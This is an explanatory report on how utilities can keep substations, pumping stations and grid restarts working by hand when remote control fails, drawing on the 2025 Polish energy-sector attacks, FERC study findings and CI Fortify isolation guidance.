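The control building of a conventional substation has a row of steel panels, often with a diagram of the substation on the front. Each breaker has a handle that closes it when turned one way and trips it when turned the other. A red lamp means the breaker is closed and a green lamp means it is open. Instrument transformers in the yard scale the line's current down to a few amperes, and copper wires carry this smaller current to the meters and protection relays.

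A local/remote switch sets whether the breaker responds to the handle or to the RTU. In the usual design, turning it to "local" physically disconnects the RTU's wires, so an intruder in the control room's computers cannot undo the crew's work.

The handle sends current from the station battery to a coil at the breaker, which typically releases a charged spring. Most such breakers also have buttons or levers in their own cabinet in the yard, and a crank to wind the spring if its motor has no power. Closing the breaker also charges the spring that opens it, so a crew can trip a closed breaker at least once without electricity. The breaker has disconnectors on either side, which are switches that leave a visible gap but can't safely interrupt a load. Crews can usually move them with a hand crank.

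### A substation with networks

In a digital substation, measurements and commands travel as network messages, usually under the international standard IEC 61850. *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026) describes how merging units beside the high-voltage equipment convert the current and voltage into a stream of numbers, typically 80 readings per cycle of the alternating current. The process network carries this stream to the relays and returns their trip commands to a device that operates the breaker's coils. The station network connects the relays to the local touchscreen and SCADA, and a shared clock keeps the readings synchronized.

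Interlocks, which block dangerous switching operations, also differ between conventional and digital substations. Conventional substations use wired contacts, or keys that a lock releases only when a particular switch is open. In a digital substation, the controller for each bay (the equipment serving one line or transformer) allows or blocks a command based on messages about the positions of the other switches. The local/remote switch may also be a setting inside that controller, which an intruder who takes over the controller could change.

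Many substations have a station network but still run copper wires to the relays. Their touchscreens can look the same as those in a fully digital substation, so someone has to inspect the wiring to know what would still work if the network failed.

### Closing one breaker after the network fails

Suppose a line's breaker is open, the substation battery is charged and the control room has lost contact with the site. In a conventional substation, the technician telephones the dispatcher, checks the relays for signs of a fault, switches the breaker to local control and turns the handle. In a digital substation, the touchscreen still works if only the outside link has failed. If a network inside the substation has also failed, the technician's options depend on which network it is.

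| Task | Conventional | Digital, station network down | Digital, process network down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the line is live | Panel voltmeter | Screen on the relay | Portable voltage detector |
| Close the breaker | Panel handle | Buttons on the bay controller | Button or lever at the breaker, if it has one |
| Apply interlocks | Wired contacts or keys | Partly, because data from other bays is missing | Crew checks each switch by eye |
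| Trip if there is a fault | Relay trips the breaker | Relay trips the breaker | Relay has no readings and cannot send a trip |

These arrangements are typical, but designs vary. Losing the clock can also matter, because a relay that combines streams from several merging units may turn off some protection functions when it can't align the streams.

### Why a breaker that moves may be unsafe to close

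Closing the breaker while the process network is down connects the line without its own protection. If a tree is still lying on the wires, the breaker will not interrupt the current. A relay at another substation will probably detect the fault, but it will act more slowly and is likely to black out the whole site.

Attackers can also disable protection directly. On 29 December 2025 they damaged equipment at the substations of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, describes two cases in which they deleted files from Hitachi protection relays, which shut down and could not be restarted. At most of the farms, the attackers also loaded corrupt firmware into the RTUs, which then restarted endlessly, and at some they wiped the computer behind the local touchscreen. The farms kept generating. The report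 mentions no process network at these sites, so the attack is evidence about networked relays and screens rather than fully digital substations.

The second danger arises when both sides of the breaker are live but not connected anywhere else. They may then run at slightly different frequencies, and the voltage across the open breaker is

voltage across breaker = 2 × normal voltage × sin(angle ÷ 2)

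where the angle is how far one side leads the other. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the angle goes through a full circle every ten seconds, and the voltage across the breaker swings between zero and twice normal. A crew that closes at a random moment has a two in three chance of doing so while that voltage is above normal. The resulting surge can damage generators. A conventional control building often has a synchroscope, a dial that shows the angle, while in a digital substation the relay or bay controller usually makes this check. A button in the yard may bypass both. The Ukrainian crews in 2015 were probably connecting dead circuits to a live grid, so they would not have faced this problem.

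Interlocks protect crews from their own mistakes. Before working on a line, crews close an earth switch, which connects the line to the ground so that it cannot become live. If somebody then closes the breaker, this causes a short circuit, possibly next to the people working. A crew that bypasses the interlocks has to inspect every switch and confirm with the dispatcher who is working where, which is slow at night and slower if the phones are bad.

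### What a utility can install, and the cost

A hard-wired backup panel gives each important breaker a handle, two lamps and basic meters that need no network. In a digital substation, the utility has to lay some of the copper wiring that the digital design was meant to eliminate, and it has to test the panel. As an illustration, if a utility has 200 substations and two people each spend four hours a year testing at each one, the work takes 1,600 hours a year, or nearly one full-time job, before travel. A utility that can't install and test panels everywhere could fit them only to the breakers it would need first after a blackout.

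A trip button is cheaper, since many breakers already have a mechanical one, and a button in the control building needs only a pair of wires to the trip coil. Either button lets the crew disconnect a line that has become dangerous, but neither can restore supply. Pressing the button on the breaker means standing beside equipment that may be failing.

Duplicate networks keep the relays working when a cable breaks or a network switch fails. But one intruder or one bad configuration file can disable both networks, particularly if they use identical devices. Some designs instead run a separate fibre from each merging unit to its relay, so protection needs neither a shared network nor a shared clock. This takes more fibres and loses some of the data sharing that makes a digital substation attractive.

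Stored configurations help a utility restore equipment that an attacker has altered. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the December attackers had also entered a smaller Polish heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7 a.m., they stopped Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded their logic from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

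Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., but the attackers stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the same PLCs again. The staff did not know this because maintenance was under way and they first blamed a contractor's mistake. Resetting the PLCs also destroyed logs that investigators needed. A utility that has to restore a controller quickly should disconnect the network first and, if it has a spare, keep the affected unit as evidence.

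Backups can't restore a device that won't start. The attackers had entered the plant through another PLC, which had a built-in cellular modem, and they corrupted its storage before leaving. A factory reset did not revive it. MBT Magazine's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* advises operators who can't yet verify firmware updates to plan for devices that are beyond repair, which means keeping spare devices as well as backups.

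Pumps commonly have a hand-off-auto switch. In "auto" the pump follows the PLC, and in "hand" it runs until somebody stops it. In a good design, the hand position sends power directly to the motor's starter but leaves the overload trip and a low-level float switch in the circuit to keep the pump from burning out or running dry. In a poor design, the switch only signals the PLC to start the pump, so it is useless once the PLC has failed. Even with a good design, somebody needs to watch the tank, because "hand" may bypass the control that stops the pump when the tank is full.

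Many pumps also have a variable-speed drive, an electronic unit with its own small computer. The attackers in Poland connected to the web pages of two such drives, though CERT Polska couldn't determine whether they changed anything. If a drive fails, the hand switch works only if the utility has installed a bypass that runs the motor at full speed. The bypass needs an extra starter, and running at full speed may strain old pipes.

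### What regulators require and governments encourage

US nuclear plants have the clearest requirement for manual backups. NRC guidance from 2012 cites an engineering standard, IEEE 603, under which operators must be able to start by hand, from the control room, every protective action that normally starts automatically. A single operation must start the action for a whole division, which is one of a plant's duplicate sets of safety equipment.

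The guidance deals with common-cause failure, the risk that duplicate channels fail together, so it also calls for manual equipment that differs from the automatic system it backs up. The NRC traces concern about common-cause failure to 1969, when US regulators asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for it, long before plants had digital safety systems. The NRC published a revision of the guidance for comment in October 2023.

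The Westinghouse AP1000 reactor has an almost entirely digital control room, but it also has a small set of dedicated backup switches and indicators, on a primary and a secondary panel, for starting safety systems by hand (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). Operators can use these to make the reactor safe but not to keep the plant generating, so a utility that wants to keep supplying power or water needs more than these controls.

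For the rest of the US energy sector, Congress has paid for research and left the decision to companies. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018) justifies the bill by noting that Ukraine, attacked in 2015, relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. The bill proposed a two-year pilot programme in which volunteer companies and the national laboratories would evaluate ways to protect the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group, and gave federal agencies no new power to regulate.

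Congress passed a version of the bill in the defence act of December 2019, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported at the time that analogue backups were among the proposed solutions. The published results listed in the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* are a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for OT, 20 categories of vulnerability and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering". Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* describes the same products. Neither lists an evaluation of analogue backups. The department's page describes the final report only as "coming soon".

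An unpublished evaluation may exist, since the 2018 bill exempted company-supplied information from disclosure. The closest published result is the June 2022 strategy, which asks engineers to consider, while designing a system, the worst an attacker could do. Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle* lists manual controls and limits on what the digital equipment can do among the options. Utilities still have no federal finding on whether a hard-wired panel is worth its cost.

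### The case for digital substations

Copper wiring also has disadvantages. A conventional substation has many wires and terminals, and a broken connection may go unnoticed until a relay has to operate. A merging unit sends data continuously, so a cut fibre raises an alarm at once. Older designs can detect some breaks too, for example by running the red lamp's current through the trip coil, so that the lamp goes dark if the circuit breaks. But a digital relay also records what happened during a fault and can show a technician which part of a system has failed. Fibre is safer to handle as well, because an open circuit in the copper wiring from a current transformer can produce a lethal voltage.

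Stored files should also make a digital substation quicker to rebuild. *Substation Bill of Materials* (2025) explains that IEC 61850 defines a common language and six types of file for describing a substation. A technician with up-to-date files can configure a replacement relay without working out its settings from paper drawings. But the files also give an attacker a plan of the site, so the utility needs to keep a copy secure from intruders and accessible to its own staff in an emergency.

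Some engineers would replace even the relays with software. *Design and Performance Assessment of a Virtualized IED for Digital Substations* (Alves Junior, Coury and Fernandes, 2025) found that relay programs running on a server responded fast enough for protection. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that UK Power Networks already runs such a system in Maidstone, Kent, and plans five more. Staff could copy a failed relay's program to a spare server, which may be faster than installing a new relay, but protection for many lines would then depend on a few servers.

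These are good reasons to build digital substations, and none of them rules out a trip button or a backup panel. There seems to be no published account of crews recovering a fully digital substation after an attack, so the faster rebuild is a reasonable but unconfirmed expectation. Many of the sites are also new. In September 2025, NamPower commissioned a substation in Namibia that Digital Substation calls Africa's first fully digital one.

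### A site check

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* lists questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life, and the laboratory has a companion workbook for substations. The check below tests equipment already installed. The inspector should choose a bay that is out of service for maintenance, with the disconnectors open on both sides, and ask for the crew that would normally be on call. The utility's safety rules apply throughout.

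1. Follow the close and trip circuits on the drawings and then in the panels. If a programmable device sits between the handle and the breaker's coil, the handle is not an independent control.
2. Unplug the bay from the station network and have the crew open and close the breaker. Repeat with the process network unplugged, and time both attempts.
3. With the networks still unplugged, feed a test current to the relay and see whether the breaker trips. If it doesn't, ask which breaker elsewhere would clear a fault on this line, and how quickly.
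4. Reconnect the networks, set the local/remote switch to local and have the control room send a command. The breaker should not move.
5. Ask the crew to show, without the touchscreen, whether each side of the breaker is live and whether the two sides are in step.
6. Close the earth switch and ask the crew to try closing the breaker by each method available. Write down what stops them, and who can authorise a bypass.
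7. Ask for the battery's last discharge test, and compare the hours it lasted with the time a crew would need to arrive.
8. Pick a relay or controller and have staff load its stored configuration onto a spare. Compare the result with the settings in use. A missing spare, password or software licence is a failure.
9. Look for factory passwords. The attackers in Poland used them on most types of device they damaged, and where the touchscreen computer had a different password, it survived.
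10. At a pumping station, switch off the PLC and turn the pump to hand. Check that it runs, and that the overload trip and low-level switch can still stop it.

If the breaker moves in step 2 but step 3 fails and no other breaker would clear the fault, the inspector should record that the crew can open this breaker by hand but cannot safely close it.

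## Sending crews to unstaffed sites

Most substations have no staff on site, and neither do most water pumping stations, sewage lift stations or pipeline valve sites. A utility that loses remote control has to send crews to them by road. An open breaker stays open until somebody reaches it, even if it would pass every step of the site check, so the length of an outage depends heavily on how many crews the utility has and how far they must drive.

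### Why the sites are empty

Utilities used to keep operators at many of their substations and pumping stations to write down meter readings and move switches when a dispatcher telephoned. Once a utility installed RTUs, the dispatcher could do both jobs from the control room, and the person on site had little left to do.

Staffing a site is also expensive. Keeping one person there around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is just over four people on 40-hour weeks, or about five with cover for leave and illness. A company with 200 substations would need around 1,000 people to do this at every site, and on most days they would have nothing to switch. A few dozen people driving from site to site can do the inspections and repairs.

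Owners have since moved some repair work off site too. CERT Polska says the substations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid are typically unmanned, and that remote access is commonly used to maintain them. When the link to such a site fails, the engineer who normally changes its settings from an office has to drive there as well.

### How long the visits take

If the crews all set out together and any crew can handle any site, then

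time to finish = rounds × (travel + work per site)

where the number of rounds is the number of sites divided by the number of crews, rounded up. Suppose each visit takes 40 minutes of driving and 20 minutes of work. (These figures, like the others in this model, are illustrative.) Ten crews can restore 30 sites in three rounds, or three hours. Five crews need six hours.

With 60 sites and five crews, the job takes twelve rounds. The crews finish the fortieth site after eight hours, about when a typical substation battery runs down. On this schedule, they reach the last 20 sites between 40 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes later, and find the relays and the RTU without power. They then have to connect a portable generator or charger at each site before they can safely close a breaker. If this adds 40 minutes to each of the last four rounds, the whole job takes 14 hours 40 minutes.

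Eight crews could reach all 60 sites before the batteries ran out. If calling people out takes an hour, the utility would need nine. Switching off non-essential equipment makes a battery last longer, but a crew has to be on site to do it, so this doesn't give crews more time to reach the last sites.

Driving takes up two thirds of each round. If traffic doubled the travel time, the ten crews with 30 sites would need five hours instead of three. Halving the working time at each site would save only half an hour per round.

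Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations in 2015 and reconnected all affected customers in just under three and a half hours. With the timings above, that would have taken ten crews, though the company's actual travel times and crew numbers may have been quite different.

The formula does not account for the order of visits. Suppose ten of the 30 sites serve 10,000 customers each and the other 20 serve 1,000 each. Ten crews finish in three hours in any order, but visiting the large sites last instead of first more than doubles the lost customer-hours.

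### Choosing who goes where

Crews are not really interchangeable, and the eight grid organisations in the FERC study had different ways of deciding who should go to which site. All eight assign people to substations where they normally work and which are near their homes, which shortens the first drive. One organisation has its field staff carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles at all times, and others keep paper instructions and diagrams at the substations they would restore first. Most of the organisations still expected traffic to delay their crews.

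Some of the organisations keep call-out lists that name staff, their skills and the substations that need people. One thought it could improve its list by assigning each person to a site in advance. Others had found it easier to train several people to do the switching at any of the substations than to keep such a list up to date with holidays and illness, so their lists assign people only to a district.

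Looser lists are less likely to fail because someone is absent. If each person is unavailable one day in ten, the chance that all 30 people on a site-by-site list can come is about 4 per cent. Naming a deputy for every site raises it to 74 per cent. Even 74 per cent is optimistic for an attack in a holiday week, such as the one in Poland on 29 December 2025, because people tend to be away at the same time.

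A utility can staff its substations in stages, and some organisations have already picked the ones they would staff first, such as those next to large power stations and those where several of the highest-voltage lines meet. Once a crew qualified to switch has finished at a substation, some organisations would replace it with people who only read the meters, and send the crew on to the next site. In the model, this keeps the number of crews from shrinking as the work goes on.

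Every person in the field also adds to the control room's work. If 30 sites each report once an hour and a call takes two minutes, the calls fill one person's hour. One organisation has a "communicator" to organise the readings, so that the dispatchers can concentrate on restoring the grid. Some organisations give their field staff a standard form to fill in, on paper or as a spreadsheet.

### Keeping people on site

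Some sites need people to stay after the first visit to keep adjusting the equipment or reading the meters. On 12-hour shifts, staffing 30 sites takes 60 crew-shifts a day. The ten crews that restored 30 sites in three hours can keep only five of them staffed, with every crew working 12 hours a day. Extending the shifts to 16 hours, the most that organisations in the FERC study would allow in an emergency, raises this to six sites and leaves the crews eight hours a day to travel, eat and sleep.

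Nobody can work like that for long. If each crew averages a more normal 42 hours a week, or three and a half shifts, the 30 sites need 120 two-person crews, a total of 240 people.

Shift changes also use time and fuel. With 40 minutes of travel each way, 60 crew-shifts a day require 80 crew-hours of driving. Substations are not stocked for a long stay. On-call staff in the FERC study usually keep some food in their vehicles, and most of the organisations would arrange meals and hotel rooms for them, as they do after storms, but a widespread blackout may cut power to the hotels too.

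One organisation in the study had a plan that needed fewer crews. It would staff some "base" substations around the clock and send crews from each base on set routes to inspect others. Crews would visit the remaining, less important substations only if something seemed wrong. Suppose six of the 30 sites are bases and the other 24 are on six routes of four sites each. At an hour per site, a crew completes a route every four hours. The bases need 12 crew-shifts a day and the routes another 12, so the utility needs 24 instead of the 60 required to staff every site.

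A fault on a route can go unnoticed for up to four hours. This is acceptable at a site where the equipment stays as the crew left it, but not at a sewage lift station that fills in 40 minutes.

Sending crews to a handful of sites is not a problem. The Record reports that in one wave of the May 2023 attacks on Danish infrastructure, the victims could no longer monitor three remote locations and had to run them by hand. Even staffing all three around the clock would have taken only six crew-shifts a day.

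### Repairing thirty damaged sites

A crew can close an undamaged breaker with twenty minutes of work, but that is not enough time to repair the kind of control equipment that attackers damaged at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025.

In the attack described in CERT Polska's first report, somebody had to go to each site because the attackers had cut off remote access. Each site had a firewall that also let engineers in remotely, and the attackers reset every one that the investigators analysed to factory settings. They also reset the serial device servers, which link older serial equipment to the network, then changed their passwords and gave them an address that no other machine can reach. CERT Polska concluded that the new passwords and addresses were meant to delay the recovery.

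| Equipment | What the attackers did | What a crew would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall and remote access | Reset it to factory settings | A saved configuration |
| Hitachi RTUs, at most sites | Loaded corrupt firmware | Good firmware, or a spare unit |
| Mikronika RTUs | Tried to delete all the files | The maker's software, or a spare unit |
| Serial device servers | Reset them and changed the password and address | Another reset on site and a saved configuration |
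| Touchscreen computers, at some sites | Wiped data | A disk copy and a software licence |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Deleted files so that the relay would not restart | A spare relay, its settings and a test set |

Suppose the repair takes five hours per site. With 40 minutes of driving, a crew can repair two sites in a 12-hour shift, so ten crews need two days for 30 sites and five crews need three. Each crew needs someone who can configure an RTU and test a relay. If the company has only two such people, the work takes eight days. The snowstorms and low temperatures in Poland that day would have lengthened every drive.

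A shortage of spare parts can limit the work more than a shortage of crews. A company with five spare RTUs can replace five damaged ones, but must wait for the supplier to replace any others it cannot repair. If the attackers have hit several owners of the same equipment, those owners will all be ordering from that supplier in the same week.

On 24 February 2022, a cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines made by Enercon in central Europe, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*. The company's service teams worked around the clock. By 22 March they had reconnected 677 wind farms and had 618 left, according to a company statement in Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. At that average pace of 26 farms a day,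 the rest would have taken until the middle of April.

The work probably started slowly and then sped up, which the average does not show. Enercon had to obtain replacement satellite modems and secured a large stock of them. It reconnected some farms over mobile networks instead. By the time of a later statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, that share of the turbines had been reconnected. The delay was tolerable because the turbines could run without the satellite link and grid operators could still limit their output. Meanwhile, the owners had to find and report faults themselves.

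On-site staff helped at the smaller Polish heat and power plant, where the wind-farm attackers stopped the PLCs on 29 December 2025. Operators began resetting them about half an hour later, when a crew 40 minutes away would still have been on the road. The comparison with the wind and solar farms is imperfect, because the plant's PLCs could still accept a reload, while many of the farms' RTUs would not start properly.

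The attack on that plant also showed a risk in a common way of avoiding visits, which is to let important RTU readings switch to a mobile phone network when the normal link fails. The FERC study lists this as a practice worth considering. In its follow-up report, CERT Polska traced the attackers from a wind farm to the plant through this kind of link. They took over the farm's cellular router, reached the distribution company's private mobile network, and found the plant's controller on it. A mobile backup can therefore save a crew a drive but also let an intruder move between sites. A crew that repairs one farm should leave its router disconnected until somebody has checked the others on the same network, even though this means going back later to reconnect it.

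### Isolation for weeks or months

Several governments now ask operators to plan for a much longer disruption than any of these. In guidance called CI Fortify, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) asked operators to be able to cut their vital OT off from the internet and other networks for three months while keeping critical services going. CISA launched an American version in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants plans for operating in isolation "for weeks to months". Operators should assume that telecommunications will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their OT.

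The joint guidance of July 2026 explains how to disconnect vital systems. The partners are agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*. Crowell & Moring notes that CI Fortify is not binding regulation but thinks companies will find it hard to ignore after an incident.

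A utility that owns the fibre or radio links to its substations may not need to send people to every site when it isolates itself. It can disconnect from the internet and from its own offices and still open breakers from the control room. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dedicated fibres for this purpose. Many utilities with scattered sites rent their links from telephone companies, and the Directorate accepts that these utilities may not be able to isolate themselves completely. It advises them to treat the rented links as potentially hostile, encrypt everything with separate devices, and consider a plan for losing the links altogether.

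The sites on rented links are therefore the ones that may need people. If 15 of a utility's 60 sites use them and all 15 need continuous staffing, that takes 30 twelve-hour crew-shifts a day, or 2,700 over three months. Sixty crews working 42 hours a week could cover those shifts. Few utilities have that many people to spare, and staffing substations takes them away from repairing lines.

The Ukrainian companies managed for most of a year without remote control, which is the best evidence that people can keep a network going that long. They probably sent crews to visit sites rather than posting them there permanently. They also had a working transmission grid and could buy fuel and spare parts. But in the crisis that CI Fortify describes, the Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders, and a neighbouring utility would probably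 have no crews to lend.

An operator that serves fewer customers needs fewer people. CISA asks operators to identify critical customers, such as military bases, and to decide how much service to guarantee them. An electricity company could then staff only the substations that supply those customers. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can prioritize some customers over others, but that the water sector isn't designed for it. A water utility has to keep pressure in pipes that all its customers share.

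Alternatively, local controllers can run the sites unattended, with crews only inspecting them. A PLC can follow its program without any outside link, as long as no intruder has changed it. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation alone is not enough because attackers often get in well before the crisis. He sells products that address this problem, but CISA's planning assumption supports his claim.

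So crews would have to check or rebuild each controller before leaving it unattended. At five hours per site plus the drive, doing this once at 30 sites takes about 170 crew-hours, while staffing them around the clock takes 720 crew-hours every day. For a utility facing three months of isolation, spare controllers and clean copies of their programs would be far more useful than a longer call-out list. The Australian guidance recommends both, with the spares stored where crews can get them quickly. Software licences tied to a server connection could still stop an operator from taking emergency steps or even practising them, and CISA has asked suppliers to look for such licences, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

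The Australian guidance lists staffing levels as one reason operators may struggle to isolate completely, but leaves each operator to work out how many people it needs. CISA has begun trial assessments of operators' ability to run in isolation. Its regional offices, which have a key role in this work, have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations.

Matthew Rogers, a control systems specialist at CISA, said in September that short, isolated tests can make a plan look sound when it isn't, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. In October, MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reported that the agency was about to launch a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. Such an exercise can show that a call-out list is out of date, but not that a drive expected to take 40 minutes takes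 90 in the dark, or how many people are still willing to work 12-hour shifts in the third week. A utility could find out more by running one district of ten sites without remote control for two weeks, with the link ready to switch back on, and recording the hours each crew spends driving, working and waiting for the dispatcher to answer.

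## Restarting a power grid without remote control

In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power by closing breakers connected to a live transmission grid. When the transmission grid is also dead, closing breakers isn't enough. Operators have to start a power station that needs no outside supply, use it to start others, and keep generation matched to demand at every step. Chile had to restart its grid in February 2025, as did Spain and Portugal two months later, and some of the backups failed in both cases.

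Operators may also have to work without SCADA, because an attacker has disabled it or because the blackout has cut off its power.

### Finding out what is left

Operators first need to know which lines and generators are available and whether any part of the grid is still running. SCADA shows them this within minutes, but when it is down they have to telephone each power station to ask about its condition and fuel, and wait for crews to report from the substations.

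One of the eight organisations in the FERC study has a partial substitute. Its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees several grid operators, uses a separate system to receive readings from phasor measurement units, which measure the electrical wave against a common clock. These readings can show whether any small islands survived. Generators in a surviving island are already running and can help to start others.

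Operators usually have to open breakers before they close any. Many breakers stay closed in a blackout because nothing tripped them. If operators left them closed, the first small generator to start would have to supply every customer on the connected lines and would stop at once. Without SCADA, which lets a dispatcher open breakers across a region from one desk, crews have to open them site by site.

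### Starting the first unit

Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate. A black-start unit carries its own supply. A hydroelectric station may need only a battery to open its water gates, and a gas turbine may use a diesel engine to start turning.

Starting a black-start unit hardly depends on SCADA. Plant staff start it from their own control room, following their own procedure, and need only a telephone line to the transmission operator. All eight organisations told FERC that their black-start units, and the units they would start next, could run without SCADA or the EMS.

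Black-start units can also fail. Portugal's two power stations with black-start capability failed in their early attempts. According to ENTSO-E (2025), they succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26 Spanish time, about three and a half and five hours after the blackout. In Chile, several black-start units started but could not synchronise with the grid, as Víctor Velar of the Chilean system operator told an industry workshop (Velar, 2025, *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*). A utility that spends heavily on backup control rooms could therefore still lose hours getting its black-start units to work.

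### Energising a path to the next plant

The operator then connects the black-start unit to a larger power station through a chain of lines and substations called a cranking path. Everything else has to stay disconnected from the path.

The main difficulty is voltage. A long line with no load produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and the generator has to absorb this power. A 345-kilovolt line produces roughly half a megavar, the unit of reactive power, per kilometre. If the first unit can absorb 20 megavars (an invented but plausible figure), it can energise only about 40 kilometres of such a line. Reactive power per kilometre grows with the square of the voltage, so the same unit could energise about 250 kilometres at 138 kilovolts. Planners can choose a lower-voltage route or connect shunt reactors to absorb the surplus.

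With SCADA, the dispatcher closes one breaker, reads the voltage at the far end of the line and decides whether to go on. Without it, somebody has to be at the far end to read a meter. Several organisations in the FERC study would compare each reading with the value an earlier simulation predicted for that step. A large difference suggests something is wrong, such as a breaker that is closed when it should be open. Some substations also have panels that sound an alarm when the voltage goes outside its limits, but only people on site will hear it.

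If the operator has to leave the planned route, perhaps because a storm has damaged a line, engineers can test a new route before anyone switches it in. They enter the crews' readings into a power-flow model, a program that calculates voltages and line loadings, on a computer that doesn't depend on SCADA.

Once the path is live, the next plant can run its pumps and start. Some organisations also give priority to nuclear plants, which need outside power even when shut down, and to gas compressor stations.

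### Adding customers in blocks

Generators need some load to run steadily, so the operator starts reconnecting customers early. Reconnecting too much load at once can collapse the island, so a common rule of thumb limits each block of load to 5 per cent of the capacity of the generators already running.

Blocks of load are also larger after hours without power, because every refrigerator, heater and pump on a feeder may start at once. The feeder can then draw well above its normal load for a while, which engineers call cold load pickup. In the FERC study, distribution companies help the transmission operator choose feeders, and their crews split feeders that would be too large.

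A simple model shows how much time the switching could take. Suppose an island starts with 200 MW of generation, each block is 5 per cent of what is running, and new generation is always ready to match the new load. The island then grows by 5 per cent at each step and reaches 10,000 MW after about 80 blocks. If a dispatcher with SCADA needs three minutes per block, that takes four hours. If the transmission operator, the substation crew and the power station have to agree on each block by telephone and need ten minutes, it takes more than 13 hours. (These timings are invented.)

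Building several islands at once saves much of this time. If eight islands each grow from 200 to 1,250 MW, each needs only 38 blocks, or a little over six hours at ten minutes a block. But each island needs its own dispatcher, its own crews and a free telephone line.

Generators are not always ready, however. *Power Markets Weekly*, a market report from the consultancy DNV, notes that coal units in Chile took around a day to supply power again. While the operator is waiting for a plant to warm up, slow switching does not delay the restart. The loss of SCADA delays a restart most when generators are ready and switching is too slow to keep up.

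### Holding the frequency

One generator in each island runs in isochronous mode, in which its governor returns the frequency to its normal value whatever the load. The governor does this without SCADA, and people are too slow to do it by hand.

Frequency is the easiest quantity for operators to monitor without SCADA. It is practically the same throughout an island, so one reading from a power station is enough. The staff of the isochronous unit can read their own meter and telephone the control centre. Voltages and line loadings differ from place to place, so the control centre needs a separate reading for each.

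The isochronous unit also needs room to adjust its output. Suppose it can produce 100 MW and is producing 60 MW. It can take on three blocks of 10 MW and still have 10 MW spare. The operator then has to ask other plants to raise their output so that it can drop back to 60 MW. In normal operation the EMS adjusts the generators automatically. In a restart without it, most of the organisations would keep a spreadsheet of the load and reserves in each island, updated by telephone calls from the plants. Some spreadsheets also predict how far the frequency will fall when the next block is connected.

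The organisations told FERC that if an attacker disabled the digital governor of the isochronous unit, they would give the unit's job to another generator. If they lost the whole plant, they would rely on their other islands, which is another reason to build several.

### Joining the islands

The two sides of a breaker must be in step before a crew closes it. All the organisations in the FERC study would send specially trained staff, such as protection technicians, to synchronise the two sides at substations chosen in advance. The technician reads the instruments on site and tells the control centre which island is running fast, and a power station adjusts its speed. This requires a good telephone line but not SCADA.

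The plant operators also have to agree on which plant controls the frequency afterwards. Two isochronous units in one island tend to work against each other, because each is set to hold its own exact speed. One has to switch to droop, the ordinary setting, in which a generator's speed falls slightly as its load rises.

The organisations might keep the islands apart while an intruder may still be in the control system, but this requires more spare capacity. Suppose there are eight islands and the largest generator in each is producing 150 MW. To survive the loss of that generator, each island needs 150 MW of spare capacity, or 1,200 MW in all. If the islands were joined, 150 MW would cover the loss of any one generator. Staying apart therefore holds back an extra 1,050 MW that could supply customers.

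As the joined grid grows, the possible failures soon become too many to work out on paper, so operators depend more on the EMS. One organisation planned to build an offline model for its staff to update with field readings every few hours. Another was developing a way to estimate the network's state from phasor measurements. The study describes both as work in progress, so nobody had yet used either for this purpose.

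### What replaces the screens

Most of the substitutes in the FERC study are simple. For example, some organisations would appoint "pinners" to put coloured pins into a paper diagram, marking which breakers are closed and which lines are live.

| Normal tool | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA display of breakers and lines | Pins, coloured markers or magnets on paper maps | Only as current as the last telephone call |
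| Remote readings of voltage and load | Crews and relay technicians reading meters on site | Needs people at every important site |
| Automatic tracking of reserves | Spreadsheet, with a laminated copy in case the computers fail | One misheard number can spoil the total |
| Analysis of possible failures | Saved studies and offline power-flow models | Slow to update as the grid grows |
| Automatic adjustment of generators | Telephone calls, or a small backup program with its own data links | Calls are slow and the backup needs working links |

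All of these depend on voice contact, so the telephone system matters more than any single substation. One practice in the study is to have staff try each method in a fixed order, starting with landlines, then radio or other wireless systems, then satellite phones. Some organisations program the emergency numbers into the satellite phones in advance. Some also make staff use the backup phones during restart exercises, which tests the phones better than checking that they switch on.

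All eight organisations wanted control over their own communications where possible, but most send mass alerts through an outside company's system. In a wide blackout, they might not know what powers that company's equipment or which networks it uses.

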